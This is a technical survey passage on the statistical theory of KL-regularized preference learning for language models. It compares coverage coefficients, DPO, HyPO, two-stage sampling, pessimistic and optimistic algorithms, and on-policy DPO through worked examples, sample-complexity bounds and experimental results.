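A simulation by Song and colleagues shows that a learner can find a good response that never appears in its data. They created 100 responses with 16 features each, made the reward linear in the features, and generated 10,000 comparisons among the first 50 responses only. The best response was not among those 50, but both DPO, which trains a policy directly on comparisons, and training with a separate reward model raised the best response's probability. They could do so because the features of the first 50 responses spanned all 16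 dimensions. The researchers then ran DPO on 500 responses with unrelated rewards and comparisons for only half of them. The average probability of the unseen responses rose even though the data contained no information about their quality.

### Why D² can be as small as the number of features

When rewards are linear in a d-dimensional feature vector φ, D² is the largest value of φᵀΣ⁻¹φ over prompts and responses, under mild conditions on the reward class. Here Σ is the average of φφᵀ under π0, a d × d matrix that measures how strongly the data vary in each direction of feature space. D² is large when some response has features in a direction that π0 rarely samples.

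D² is at least d, because the average of φᵀΣ⁻¹φ under π0 is the trace of Σ⁻¹Σ, which is d, and the largest value is at least the average. A sampling distribution that minimizes the largest value is called a G-optimal design. The Kiefer-Wolfowitz theorem, a classical result on the design of experiments, shows that this minimum is d. Zhao and colleagues cite G-optimal design when they state that some π0 has D² of order d, however many responses there are.

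In the example, the class in which the third reward is twice the second has two free numbers, so d = 2. The best design samples the first and third responses half the time each. It never samples the second, because any difference between two candidates is twice as large on the third response and so easier to detect in noisy ratings. This design has D² = 2, compared with 31 for the example's π0.

The result shows only that a good sampling distribution exists. Supervised fine-tuning does not ensure that a model samples all feature directions evenly. If a feature appears in only one response in a million, and is about as strong as other features when it appears, D² is about a million or more even when d is 10. The theorem also lets the designer choose the prompts, but in RLHF they come from users. A feature that matters for only one prompt in a thousand can therefore keep D² near 1,000 or above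 for any π0. Replacing D² with d in a sample size is justified only for data from a well-designed distribution, and a developer who samples from a checkpoint cannot be sure of having such data.

### Which conditions imply which

C_KL and C* never exceed C_GL. C* is also at most C_KL if the KL budget is large enough to include π*. However, a bound on a smaller coefficient does not bound a larger one. If we add to the example a fourth response that π0 never gives, C_GL becomes infinite, but C* stays at 29.5 because π* never gives that response either.

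With a single prompt, D² is at most C_GL, because a squared difference at one response is at most the average squared difference divided by that response's probability. D² can exceed C_GL when there are many prompts. The table compares the original example with the two variations above.

| Setting | C_GL | C_KL (ρ = 0.9) | C* | D² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 100 | 33 | 29.5 | 100 |
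| Third reward known to be twice the second | 100 | 33 | 29.5 | 31 |
| 1,000 such prompts with unrelated rewards | 100 | 100 | 29.5 | 100,000 |

Knowing more about the reward lowers only D². Adding prompts with unrelated rewards leaves C_GL and C* unchanged but raises D² a thousandfold, because ratings for one prompt don't help with the others. Local and reward-based coverage are not comparable, since either can be much smaller than the other. Zhao and colleagues explain that local coverage limits the policies under consideration, while D² depends on the reward functions.

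The same mismatch appears when we look only at responses the optimal policy gives. *Towards a Sharp Analysis* averages the value behind D² over responses drawn from π* and compares this average with C*. The average is about 32 in the original example. In one of the paper's constructions, the features of a rare third response are the sum of the features of two common ones. If π0 gives the third response once in 1,000 samples and π* gives it half the time, C* is 500. The average is only about 3, because ratings of the common responses determine the reward of the rare one.

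The paper's other construction has many rare responses with unrelated rewards, for example 100 responses with probability 0.001 each, plus one common response with probability 0.9. Half of the rare responses have reward 1, and all other responses have reward 0. With η ≈ 2.9, C* is 10, but the average is about 527 because the learner has to estimate the reward of each good response separately. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* constructs similar cases for the reversed KL penalty.

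Comparisons between theorems therefore depend on which coefficient each one uses. Zhao and colleagues state their main fast-rate theorem with D², give a separate result for C_KL, and use C_GL only to describe the older argument. If a later paper's comparison table lists the main theorem under C_GL, the correct coefficient is D². With linear rewards and well-designed sampling, using C_GL raises the stated requirement from order d to at least the number of possible responses. With many unrelated prompts, it makes the requirement look weaker than it is.

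### Coverage in offline and online training

In 2024, Song and colleagues used global and local coverage to explain why reinforcement learning often works better than Rafailov and colleagues' direct preference optimization (DPO). Both methods start from a fixed set of comparisons. Song and colleagues call reinforcement learning "online" because it samples from the current policy during training, although it uses no new human judgements.

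DPO does not train a separate reward model. Every policy π is optimal for the reward (1/η)·log[π(a|x)/π0(a|x)], up to a constant for each prompt, so DPO adjusts π until this implied reward fits the comparisons. It never samples from the policy. Song and colleagues call such methods offline contrastive.

The difference matters for responses that π0 does not produce. A policy trained against a reward model is a tilted version of π0, so it gives those responses zero probability too. DPO can give them positive probability, because its implied reward only needs to be accurate on the data.

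Song and colleagues prove this with an example that has three responses, where π0 gives positive probability only to the first two. Suppose DPO's implied reward is too low by 0.01 on both. With η = 5, DPO then gives each of them e^(−0.05) ≈ 95.1 percent of its optimal probability. The remaining 4.9 percent has to go to the third response. Because π0 gives that response zero probability, the KL divergence is infinite and J = −∞, the worst possible value, even though DPO fits the data almost perfectly.

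A language model gives every string some positive probability, so the loss in practice would be finite, but it can still be large. Suppose π0 = (0.91, 0.09, 10^−20), with the usual rewards and η = 5. The same error of 0.01 leads to a loss of about 0.37, while the best achievable value of J is about 0.25. The trained policy scores about −0.12, which is worse than the 0.23 or so that π0 scores. The implied reward of the third response is wrong by more than 7, but π0 gives that response so rarely that the error has almost no effect on the average.

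Identity preference optimization (IPO), another offline method, fails in a similar way. If π0 gives the first two responses half the time each and never gives the third, IPO's objective determines only the ratio between the first two probabilities, so the learned policy can put any amount of probability on the third response without changing the objective's value.

Song and colleagues also prove upper bounds. If the reward implied by DPO or learned for reinforcement learning has a mean squared error of s under π0, the loss is at most of order C_GL·√s for DPO and C_KL·√s for reinforcement learning. The second bound requires a reward model with bounded output. For rewards up to B, the KL budget in C_KL is 2ηB.

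These results are strong evidence that DPO needs broad coverage, but they don't measure how much better reinforcement learning is. In the original three-response example, the budget is 2 × 5 × 1 = 10, which is above 4.6, so C_KL equals C_GL and the two bounds are the same. The proof also uses the older decomposition of the loss, and Zhao and colleagues calculate that the bound for reinforcement learning corresponds to about C_KL²/ε² samples, which is the slow rate. Song and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown that reinforcement learning needs local coverage.

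The later paper *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) disputes whether global coverage is enough for DPO. It gives an example with three responses, unlimited comparisons and exact optimization. Depending on how often each pair appears in the data, DPO moves the policy in the right direction, in the wrong direction, or perhaps not at all. The example does not contradict Song and colleagues' theorem, which assumes that the implied reward is accurate on average under π0. If no policy in the class implies an accurate reward, that assumption fails however good the coverage is.

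### A hybrid method and its results

Song and colleagues proposed hybrid preference optimization (HyPO) to fix DPO without training a reward model. At each step, HyPO computes the DPO loss on a batch of existing comparisons. It then samples responses from the current policy and uses them, without labels, to estimate and penalize the KL divergence from π0. The online version of the method in *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* also uses fixed comparisons for preferences and unlabelled samples for regularization.

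The first experiment used the TL;DR summarization dataset and two small Pythia models, with 1.4 billion and 2.8 billion parameters. GPT-4 judged the summaries. The table gives averages over three runs.

| Model | Method | Win rate | KL divergence from π0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| Pythia 1.4B | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| Pythia 2.8B | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

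HyPO won more often than DPO and stayed closer to π0 at both model sizes, but each training run took 4 to 5 hours, compared with 1 to 2 hours for DPO. Its win rate was still below PPO's, which suggests to Song and colleagues that their theory may not explain all of PPO's advantage. They suggest that a separate reward model may generalize better.

The second experiment fine-tuned the last four layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct for general chat. On AlpacaEval 2.0, an automatic comparison of chat responses, the length-adjusted win rate was 26.0 percent for the original model, 28.4 percent after DPO and 30.7 percent after HyPO. On MT-Bench, which scores conversations out of 10, the averages were 8.10, 7.75 and 8.09, so HyPO avoided most of DPO's decline but did not improve on the original model. HyPO also penalized response length in this experiment, so the KL term may not account for the whole difference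 between the two methods. Training took 18 hours with HyPO, compared with 3 hours with DPO.

These 2024 results support the prediction that DPO drifts further from π0 when nothing checks its samples. They give much less support to local coverage as an explanation of good performance, because even the smallest KL divergence in the TL;DR experiment was 27.1. At least one response must therefore be e^27.1 or more times as likely under that policy as under π0, so any KL ball large enough to contain the policy has a C_KL above 500 billion.

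## Algorithms that rely on coverage

A learner needs more feedback when π0 has poor coverage, and how much more depends on when the learner can collect data. With a fixed dataset from π0, a coverage coefficient multiplies the η/ε samples needed to reach a loss of ε. If the learner can collect more data after fitting a first reward estimate, coverage instead affects a separate term that hardly grows as ε shrinks.

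### Two-stage sampling

The algorithm that Zhao and colleagues proposed in 2024 collects feedback in two batches:

1. Draw m responses from π0, ask people to rate them, and fit a reward estimate R̂0 by least squares.
2. Draw n more responses from the tilted policy for R̂0, and ask people to rate those too.
3. Fit a new estimate R̂ to all m + n ratings, and output its tilted policy.

For rewards between 0 and B, the loss is of order ε with high probability if m is of order η²D²·B²·log N_R and n is of order (η/ε)·B²·log N_R.

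The first batch has to make the estimate accurate to within 1/η on every response. Once m exceeds 128·η²D²·B²·log(2N_R/δ), the mean squared error under π0 falls below 1/(η²D²). By the definition of D², the squared error on any single response is at most D² times this mean, so it is below 1/η².

An error of 1/η changes a response's weight in the tilted policy by at most a factor of e. The final estimate is also within 1/η of the true reward, because the learner fits it to both batches, so the reward functions that define any two of the tilted policies in the proof differ by at most 2/η. Each response's weight and the normalizing constant therefore each change by at most a factor of e², and the probabilities differ by at most a factor of e⁴ ≈ 55. The loss depends on the squared error averaged over a policy between π* and the final policy. That error is at most 55 times the error under the policy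 that supplied the second batch, so the loss is of order η·log N_R/n, without D².

In the three-response example, η = 5, so the reward estimates from the first batch must be accurate to within 0.2. In the worst case, they are 0.2 too high for the first two responses and 0.2 too low for the third. The resulting policy still gives the third response 5.4 percent of the time, compared with 1 percent under π0, so the second batch contains about five times as many ratings of it as an equally large batch from π0 would.

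A learner that drew all its data from π0 would need about ηD²/ε ratings, because the error that determines the loss could be D² times the error under π0. With two batches, it needs about η²D² + η/ε ratings. The table compares these counts for η = 10 and D² = 10,000, omitting constants and the common factor B²·log N_R.

| Target loss ε | First batch, η²D² | Second batch, η/ε | All data from π0, ηD²/ε |
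|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 10,000,000 |
| 0.001 | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 100,000,000 |
| 0.00001 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 10,000,000,000 |

The first batch is smaller than the second only when ε is below 1/(ηD²), which is 10⁻⁵ here. At more realistic targets, nearly all the ratings go into the first batch, and reducing the loss from 0.01 to 0.001 adds less than 1 percent to the total. The 1/ε rate therefore describes only a small part of the total in this range. Using two batches still reduces the number of ratings compared with one, by a factor of about 10 at ε = 0.01 and about 100 at ε = 0.001. However, with the constants from the proof and a log N_R of 30, the first batch alone would need more than 4 billion ratings.

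The upper and lower bounds that Zhao and colleagues describe as matching match only when ε is below 1/(ηD²), because the lower bound, of order η·log N_R/ε, does not contain D². The lower bound therefore does not establish whether a learner needs the η²D² ratings in the first batch.

Zhao and colleagues also prove a result for local coverage, with a KL budget of 2ηB. It requires on the order of C_KL·η/ε ratings, so coverage again multiplies the number of ratings. The proof compares the relevant policies directly with π0 and does not use the closeness of the policy that supplied the second batch. In the three-response example, C_KL is 100 at this budget. For ε = 0.01, the local result requires about 50,000 ratings, compared with 3,000 for the result with D², ignoring constants and common factors. They leave open whether the number of ratings can depend additively on coverage in the local case.

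When the feedback is comparisons, the learner draws two responses per prompt from the same policy, and a factor of order e^B replaces B² in both batch sizes. The two batches are still equal in size at 1/(ηD²).

The method collects feedback with only two versions of the model, whereas the algorithm of Xiong and colleagues needs roughly d·log d batches. Zhao and colleagues argue that this suits human feedback, which is expensive to collect while a model is still changing.

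They tested the method in a simulation with five actions and contexts drawn at random from the unit sphere in 10 dimensions. Each action's reward was the inner product of the context with a hidden vector of norm 5 for that action, and π0 chose uniformly among the actions. Over 10 repetitions, two equal batches gave a much smaller loss than the same number of comparisons from π0. The simulation does not test poor coverage. If the contexts are spread evenly over the sphere, D² for ratings is 50, the smallest possible value for a reward with 50 unknown weights.

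### Learning from a fixed dataset

A developer with only an existing dataset from π0 cannot collect the second batch. Overrating a rare response is then far worse than underrating it. For example, suppose two responses both have a reward of 0.5, π0 gives the second one only once in 10,000 samples, and η = 20. A dataset of 2,000 ratings probably doesn't include the second response. If the learner overrates it by 0.5, the learned policy gives it 69 percent of the time and loses 0.29, whereas underrating it by the same amount loses only about 0.000005.

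*Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (2025) uses this asymmetry to obtain a 1/ε rate with coverage of the optimal policy only. Its algorithm, KL-PCB, fits a reward by least squares and then subtracts a margin β·D(x,a) from the estimate for each prompt x and response a. Here D²(x,a) is the ratio whose largest value defines D², evaluated at (x,a), and β shrinks like √(log N_R/n). With high probability the margin is at least as large as the estimation error everywhere, so the adjusted estimate never exceeds the true reward. The algorithm outputs the tilted policy for this adjusted estimate.

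This pessimism removes the intermediate policy from the bound on the loss. Let Δ(x,a) be the adjusted estimate minus the true reward, so that Δ is never positive, and let q_γ be the policy a fraction γ of the way from π* to the learned policy, as before. For a single prompt, the derivative of the mean of Δ² under q_γ is

η·[mean of Δ³ − (mean of Δ²)·(mean of Δ)],

which is η times the covariance of Δ² and Δ. For numbers that are never positive, a larger Δ means a smaller Δ², so this covariance cannot be positive. The mean squared error is therefore largest at γ = 0, where q_γ is π*. Moving towards the learned policy shifts probability away from the responses that the learner underrates most.

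The loss is then at most of order η·D²(π*)·log N_R/n, where D²(π*) is the average of D²(x,a) over responses drawn from π*. This average is about 32 in the three-response example. The learner needs about η·D²(π*)·log N_R/ε ratings when ε is small enough. Xiong and colleagues had also analysed a pessimistic learner but obtained only a 1/ε² rate.

The same paper proves that a multiplicative dependence on coverage is unavoidable for fixed data from π0. For any algorithm, there is a problem with single-policy coverage at most C* that requires on the order of

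C*·log N_R·min(η/ε, 1/ε²)

ratings. The proof covers η above 4·log 2 ≈ 2.8 and C* between 2 and e^(η/4). For η = 10 the upper end is only about 12, although C* can be as large as e^10 ≈ 22,000 with rewards between 0 and 1, so the theorem does not establish the full cost when coverage is very poor.

The lower bound explains why the second batch in two-stage sampling helps. With ε = 0.001 in the three-response example, the fixed-data method needs about 160,000 ratings and two-stage sampling needs about 7,500, ignoring constants and the common factor log N_R. The upper and lower bounds for fixed data don't match exactly, because one uses D²(π*) and the other uses C*.

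KL-PCB also requires the developer to compute D(x,a). This is straightforward when rewards are unrelated or linear, but for neural networks the paper points only to heuristics.

### Penalties with stronger curvature

The need for coverage comes partly from the KL penalty. An f-divergence is the average, over responses drawn from π0, of f(π(a|x)/π0(a|x)) for some convex function f. For the KL divergence, f(z) = z·log z. Its second derivative is 1/z, so its curvature approaches zero as π makes a response increasingly likely relative to π0.

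To second order, a small reward error Δ causes a loss of at most η/2 times the sum over responses of π0·Δ²/f″(z), where z is the ratio π/π0. With KL, f″ = 1/z, so dividing by it turns π0 into π, and the squared error is weighted by the trained policy. If f″ is instead at least α everywhere, the sum is at most 1/α times the mean squared error under π0, the policy that supplied the data. A plain least-squares estimate without pessimism then reaches a loss of ε with about η·log N_R/(αε) ratings, a rate that has no coverage coefficient. *Towards a Sharp Analysis* proves this rate and a matching lower bound.

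The smaller number of ratings is enough to learn a different optimal policy, however, because the score has changed. The chi-squared divergence has f(z) = (z − 1)²/2 and α = 1. In the three-response example with η = 5, its optimum is about (0.74, 0.21, 0.05), with an average reward of 0.30, whereas the KL optimum has an average reward of 0.50. Under the chi-squared penalty, the optimal policy can make a response at most 1 + ηB times as common as it is under π0, instead of e^(ηB) times. The chi-squared optimum gives the third response the same 29.5 percent probability as the KL optimum only when η is raised to about 43, and it then gives the first response zero probability.

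The paper's experiments compare the KL and chi-squared penalties on small problems. In two-armed bandits taken from the lower-bound proofs, the average loss over 100 trials fell roughly as 1/n under both penalties. The researchers also simulated linear bandits with three reference policies. The first was uniform, the second put 90 percent of its probability on the four worst actions, and the third put 95 percent on the 20 worst. The second and third spread their remaining probability evenly over the other actions. Under KL, the loss curves for the three policies stayed apart, but under chi-squared they nearly coincided at large sample sizes.

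An experiment on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, compared a uniform reference policy with one that chose a fixed action half the time and a uniformly random action otherwise. The second policy halves the probability of every other action, which is a mild reduction in coverage. The KL losses differed at small sample sizes, but the difference disappeared as the data grew, so the experiment gives little evidence that the reduced coverage does lasting harm.

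### How repeated rounds improve coverage

Two-stage sampling updates the data-collecting policy once. In *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) analyse updating it in every round. In their version of on-policy DPO, the current policy generates two responses to each prompt in a batch, and an annotator picks the better one. DPO then trains the next policy on that batch alone, with π0 as the reference throughout. The algorithm has no exploration bonus.

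The theorem concerns policies of the form π_θ(a|x) proportional to π0(a|x)·exp(θ·φ(x,a)), where φ(x,a) is a vector of d features with norm at most 1. The reference policy π0 has θ = 0, and the optimal policy π* has θ = θ*, which is η times the reward's weights. Kim and colleagues measure coverage by C(r), the largest ratio of the variance of any combination of features under π* to its variance under any policy whose θ is within distance r of θ*. C(0) is 1, and C(r) is at most e^(2r).

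They make four assumptions:

- Preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, and the annotator labels according to the true reward.
- The optimal policy belongs to the class, and θ* has length at most R.
- Under π*, the variance of the features is at least λ in every direction. Since the features have length at most 1, λ cannot exceed 1/d.
- The square root of C(r) is a convex function of r, or C satisfies a somewhat weaker growth condition. The bound e^(2r) always qualifies, so it can replace C if necessary.

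The paper allows several ways of measuring distance, and the formulas here use ordinary Euclidean distance. Suppose each of K rounds uses n comparisons. Choose a shrinkage factor s between 0 and 1 and a failure probability δ, and define

ξ = 52·e^(4R/η)·d/(λ·s²·n) · log(9RKn/(ηδ)).

If R and √C(R) are at least of order η and ξ is at most of order 1/C(R), then with probability at least 1 − δ

KL(π_K‖π*) ≤ ‖θ_K − θ*‖² ≤ max(e²η²ξ, R²·s^(2K)),

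where π_K is the final policy and θ_K its parameter. The second term in the maximum shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds, and the first falls as 1/n, up to a logarithm. Since the regularized loss is KL(π_K‖π*)/η, this is again the fast rate.

The proof shows that if the current policy is at distance r from θ*, the next one is within a constant times √(C(r)/n) of θ*. A smaller distance means better coverage, which makes the next batch more informative. The table shows this bound round by round for R = 5 in the worst case, C(r) = e^(2r), with a batch just large enough to halve the distance in the first round.

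| Round | Distance before | Coverage C(r) | Distance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 22,026 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 148 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 0.21 | 1.5 | 0.021 |
| 4 | 0.021 | 1.04 | 0.017 |

Coverage is nearly perfect after three rounds, and further progress requires larger batches. If all four batches came from π0, the same bound would guarantee only a distance of at most 1.25. Guaranteeing 0.017 with π0 alone would take about 21,000 batches. These ratios show how the mechanism works, but the constants are again far from practical. With d = 10, λ = 0.1, η = 5 and a 5 percent chance of failure, the formula requires more than 800 billion comparisons per batch.

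Kim and colleagues also prove that a learner using only comparisons between responses from π0 may need at least on the order of C(R)/ε_θ² comparisons to get within ε_θ of θ*. On-policy DPO needs about R²/ε_θ² + C(R)·log(R/ε_θ), if the dimension is at most polynomial in R and R is of order η, which amounts to assuming bounded rewards. They call the difference exponential, which is accurate for the factor multiplying C(R), since it falls from 1/ε_θ² to log(R/ε_θ). But both totals still grow as 1/ε_θ², and for very small errors their ratio approaches C(R)/R², up to logarithms. This growth is consistent with the fast rate because the regularized loss is proportional to the square of a small error in θ.

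The rounds can differ in size. If C(r) grows sufficiently faster than r², the developer can start with a large batch, shrink the batches exponentially, and finish with one large batch. This takes on the order of log R rounds, regardless of the target error, and the total sample size is of the same order as the first and last batches combined. The procedure resembles two-stage sampling, with one large batch to overcome poor coverage and another to reach the target accuracy.

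Another variant removes the coverage coefficient. In each of two rounds, half the comparisons come from the current policy and half from a fixed design that spreads the data over all feature directions. The required batch size is then of order d·R²/ε_θ², up to logarithms, where ε_θ now measures error weighted by how much each feature varies under π*. But the developer has to choose prompts as well as responses, and the construction requires solving an optimization problem over the possible responses for every prompt. This seems hard to do when the possible responses are all strings of a given length.

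### The three methods compared

The table gives how much feedback each method needs to reach a regularized loss of ε, leaving out constants and logarithms of ε. It assumes rewards between 0 and 1 for the first two methods and R of order η for the third.

| | Two-stage sampling | Pessimism with fixed data | On-policy DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batches of feedback | 2 | 1 | About log(1/ε) |
| Feedback needed | log N_R·(η²D² + η/ε) | log N_R·η·D²(π*)/ε | (d/λ)·(C(R) + η/ε) |
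| Effect of coverage | Added | Multiplied | Added |
| What π0 must cover | Every response, as measured by reward differences | The responses that π* gives | The feature directions that vary under π* |
| Reward class | General | General | Linear |

The coefficients measure different things, so the formulas do not show which method needs the least feedback on a given problem. In the proofs, the first batch in two-stage sampling must bring every reward error below 1/η, which accounts for the factor η². But an early round of on-policy DPO only has to reduce the distance from θ* by a constant factor, because later rounds can reduce it further.

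### Experiments with on-policy DPO

Kim and colleagues first tested on-policy DPO on TL;DR summarization with a small Pythia model and β = 0.1 (η = 10). In each of five rounds, the model wrote two summaries per prompt, and a larger, 6.9-billion-parameter reward model chose between them. They compared this with DPO trained for five passes over the data from the first round. GPT-5 mini judged the summaries against those of the original model. Averaged over five runs, on-policy DPO achieved a clearly higher win rate and reward. DPO on the fixed data levelled off early and even declined after its first pass.

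The second experiment trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for general chat, using labels from a different reward model. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, where the original model scored 31.97 percent. In fixed-data training, DPO and preference distillation made three passes over the data, and REBEL made five.

| Method | Fixed data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
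|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 41.26 | 39.83 | 43.16 | 45.44 | – | – |
| Preference distillation | 36.45 | 37.89 | 41.38 | 43.99 | – | – |
| REBEL | 33.85 | 40.84 | 43.02 | 43.81 | 43.63 | 42.90 |
| REBEL with calibration | – | 39.02 | 42.16 | 42.67 | 43.90 | 44.07 |

The last three methods learn from the reward model's scores instead of its preference labels. Preference distillation trains on the probability that one response is preferred to another, and REBEL trains the policy to match differences in score. Exact scores contain no labelling noise, so the error of the learned policy can fall as 1/n instead of 1/√n, until it reaches the error of the reward model.

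REBEL penalizes departures from the previous round's policy rather than from π0, so if every round is solved exactly, K rounds have the same effect as one round with η multiplied by K. In the three-response example, two rounds with η = 5 produce the optimum for η = 10, which gives the third response about 92 percent of the time. Kim and colleagues predicted that the policy would eventually collapse onto the highest-scoring responses and that quality would decline. REBEL's win rate peaked in round 3, but it fell by less than one point afterwards. The calibrated version, which subtracts part of the reward that the policy has already learned, continued to improve.

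These results show that fresh responses help, but they are weak evidence that better coverage is the reason. In the summarization experiment, on-policy DPO received five batches of labels and the comparison method received one, so the methods differed in the amount of feedback as well as its source. A closer test of the theory would give the comparison method five batches of new responses from π0. The outcomes were win rates, reward scores and benchmark accuracy, none of which measures coverage. Results on the general benchmarks were also mixed. DPO on fixed data scored higher than the final on-policy model on TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common misconceptions (57.16 against 55.54), and on the ARC science questions (65.61 against 64.51).

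## Logarithmic regret without a stated coverage assumption

The guarantees for two-stage sampling, pessimism and on-policy DPO all contain a coefficient for how well π0 covers certain responses. A learner that collects ratings continuously can instead choose responses whose rewards are still uncertain. Zhao and colleagues proved in 2025 that such a learner has regularized regret of order η·d_R·log(N_R·T) after T rounds, with no coverage coefficient in the bound. To their knowledge, this was the first logarithmic regret bound for KL-regularized contextual bandits. The bound still depends on the eluder dimension d_R, which measures how often new data can differ from what the learner predicted from earlier data.

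### The KL-UCB algorithm

The algorithm, KL-UCB, adapts a classical bandit strategy. UCB stands for "upper confidence bound", and a UCB learner treats each action's reward as if it were as high as the data plausibly allow. In each round, KL-UCB does the following:

1. Draw a prompt, sample one response from the current policy, and ask for a rating.
2. Fit a reward estimate R̂ by least squares to all ratings so far.
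3. Compute a bonus b(x,a) = min(1, β·U(x,a)) for each prompt and response, where U is the uncertainty from the definition of the eluder dimension. Only reward functions that stay close to R̂ on the past data count in this calculation.
4. Use the tilted policy for R̂ + b in the next round. It is proportional to π0(a|x)·exp(η·(R̂(x,a) + b(x,a))).

Zhao and colleagues choose β so that, with probability at least 1 − δ, R̂ + b is at least as high as the true reward for every prompt and response in every round. This requires β² = 16·log(N_R·T/δ). (Their theorem gives this value for β itself, but the proof uses it for β².)

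In the three-response example, suppose the learner has 90, 9 and 1 ratings of the three responses, its estimates are exact, and the bonus is 0.5/√N for a response with N ratings. The bonuses are then about 0.05, 0.17 and 0.50. The next policy is about (0.13, 0.11, 0.76), whereas the optimal policy is (0.49, 0.22, 0.30). The learner temporarily overuses the third response because it has seen only one rating of it. The regret in that round is 0.094, slightly more than the untrained reference policy's 0.088. After 100 ratings of the third response, its bonus falls to 0.05.

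### How optimism moves the error onto the policy played

Let Δ = R̂ + b − R be the error of the optimistic estimate. Optimism reverses the argument for pessimism. When Δ is never negative, a larger Δ also means a larger Δ², so the covariance of the two is at least zero. The mean squared error is then largest at the end of the path from π* to the policy π_t that the learner plays, instead of at π*. Therefore

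J(π*) − J(π_t) ≤ (η/2)·(mean of Δ² under π_t).

Zhao and colleagues state the bound with η instead of η/2.

For example, if the learner overrates the third response by 0.1 and gets the others right, it plays the third response 41 percent of the time and loses 0.0058. The mean squared error under its own policy is 0.0041, which gives a bound of 0.0102. Using the mean squared error under π0, which is 0.0001, would give 0.00025, less than the true loss.

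This matters because the learner samples the next response to be rated from π_t. It therefore collects ratings on the same responses where its errors add to its regret, and the proof does not need to compare the probabilities that two policies give to a response. Analyses of methods that learn from π0's samples do need this comparison, which is why they depend on coverage.

The error Δ is at most 2b, so the loss in each round is at most a constant times η times the mean of the squared bonus b² under π_t. The squared bonus is at most β²·min(1, U²), and the sum of min(1, U²) over any sequence of T rounds is at most d_R by definition. Summing over rounds therefore gives a total loss of order η·β²·d_R, as stated.

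Earlier analyses of optimistic learners dropped the KL terms and bounded regret by the sum of the bonuses b instead of the sum of b². For example, if a single response has a bonus of 1/√N after N ratings, the bonuses sum to about 2,000 over a million rounds, while their squares sum to about 14.

Zhao and colleagues motivate their work by observing that developers have built strong open-source chatbots from fewer than 100,000 samples, but the theorem does not explain why so few are enough. With the paper's constants, the bound on total regret is 64·η·d_R·log(N_R·T/δ). Suppose the linear class has 10 features, with log N_R = 30, η = 5, δ = 0.05 and d_R exactly 10·log T. After 10 million rounds, the bound is about 2.5 million, or 0.25 per round, which is nearly three times the loss of the untrained policy in the three-response example.

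### Problems with several steps

The same paper extends the method to problems in which each action changes the state, such as a conversation with several turns. If there are H steps, the learner estimates the value of each action at each step, including the best regularized value it can obtain afterwards, and adds a bonus to that estimate. Regret is then of order

η·H²·d_F·log(N·T·H/δ),

where d_F is the sum over steps of the eluder dimensions of the value functions, and N measures the size of the classes of value functions and bonuses. The theorem assumes that these classes contain the true values and remain closed under one step of backward calculation.

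The proof replaces π* with the learned policy one step at a time. Consecutive policies differ at only one step, so the bandit argument applies to the difference in their values and gives η times a squared error. The error in a value estimate accumulates over all remaining steps. The square of a sum of up to H errors is at most H times the sum of their squares, and summing over the H replacements adds another factor of H.

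If each of 100 tokens is a separate step, H² is 10,000 and d_F is a sum of 100 eluder dimensions. Treating the whole response as one action avoids the factor H². Zhao and colleagues describe the dependence on H as a drawback of their logarithmic bound and leave improving it to future work.

### Greedy sampling

KL-UCB is difficult to run on a language model because computing each bonus requires searching over pairs of reward functions that fit the past ratings. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) proved in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* that a learner can drop the bonus and still achieve logarithmic regret.

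In each round of the algorithm, the current policy writes one response and π0 writes another, and a rater picks the better one. The learner refits its preference model by maximum likelihood to all comparisons so far. Under the Bradley-Terry model, it then plays the tilted policy for the estimated reward. The algorithm is "greedy" in that it uses its estimate without adjusting for uncertainty. It still samples from a tilted policy, so it does not always choose the response with the highest estimate. The regret counts only the current policy's losses, not those from π0's responses.

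In an ordinary bandit problem, a greedy learner can fail permanently. If the best action gets a few unlucky ratings, the learner switches to another action, never tries the best one again, and so never corrects its mistake. The KL penalty prevents this. With rewards between 0 and 1, the factor exp(η·R) lies between 1 and e^η for every response. The normalizing constant Z(x) is the average of these factors under π0, so it lies in the same range. Dividing one by the other gives

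e^(−η) ≤ π(a|x)/π0(a|x) ≤ e^η

for every policy that could be optimal. No estimate can remove a response that π0 gives. In the three-response example, suppose the learner wrongly concludes that the third response has a reward of 0. Its tilted policy still gives that response about once in 355 samples. Since π0 also supplies the other half of each comparison, the third response appears there once in 100 rounds as well.

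The proof uses this ratio bound instead of optimism. The loss depends on the squared error under an unknown policy q_γ between π* and the policy played. That error is at most e^η times the error under π0, which is at most e^η times the error under the policy played. This introduces a factor of e^(2η) into the bound, and the eluder dimension bounds the remaining sum as before.

Wu and colleagues also cover preferences that no reward function can represent, such as when raters prefer response A to B, B to C, and C to A. A general preference model assigns a probability to every pair of responses, and the learner looks for a policy that does well against any opponent. Two policies play a game in which the score is the first policy's probability of winning, and each player incurs a KL penalty for departing from π0. The game has a unique equilibrium, in which both players use the same policy. That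 policy is π0 tilted by a "reward" equal to each response's probability of winning against the equilibrium policy. Since this probability lies between 0 and 1, the ratio bound applies again. A policy's loss is the equilibrium value minus its score against the opponent that lowers that score the most.

For both kinds of preference, Wu and colleagues state a regret bound of order

exp(η)·d·log(N·T/δ),

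where d and N are the eluder dimension and size of the class of rewards or preference models. For general preferences, earlier work had implied only √T regret. But exp(η) in these theorems is shorthand for a larger quantity. The proof for Bradley-Terry preferences gives a factor of 4η·e^(2η+1). For general preferences, the largest term is 16·η³·e^(9η), because an error in the estimated preferences also makes the learner prepare for the wrong opponent. The table shows the factors that multiply the eluder dimension and the logarithm in each proof.

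| η | KL-UCB, ratings | Greedy, Bradley-Terry | Greedy, general preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 80 | 130,000 |
| 5 | 320 | 1.2 million | 7 × 10²² |
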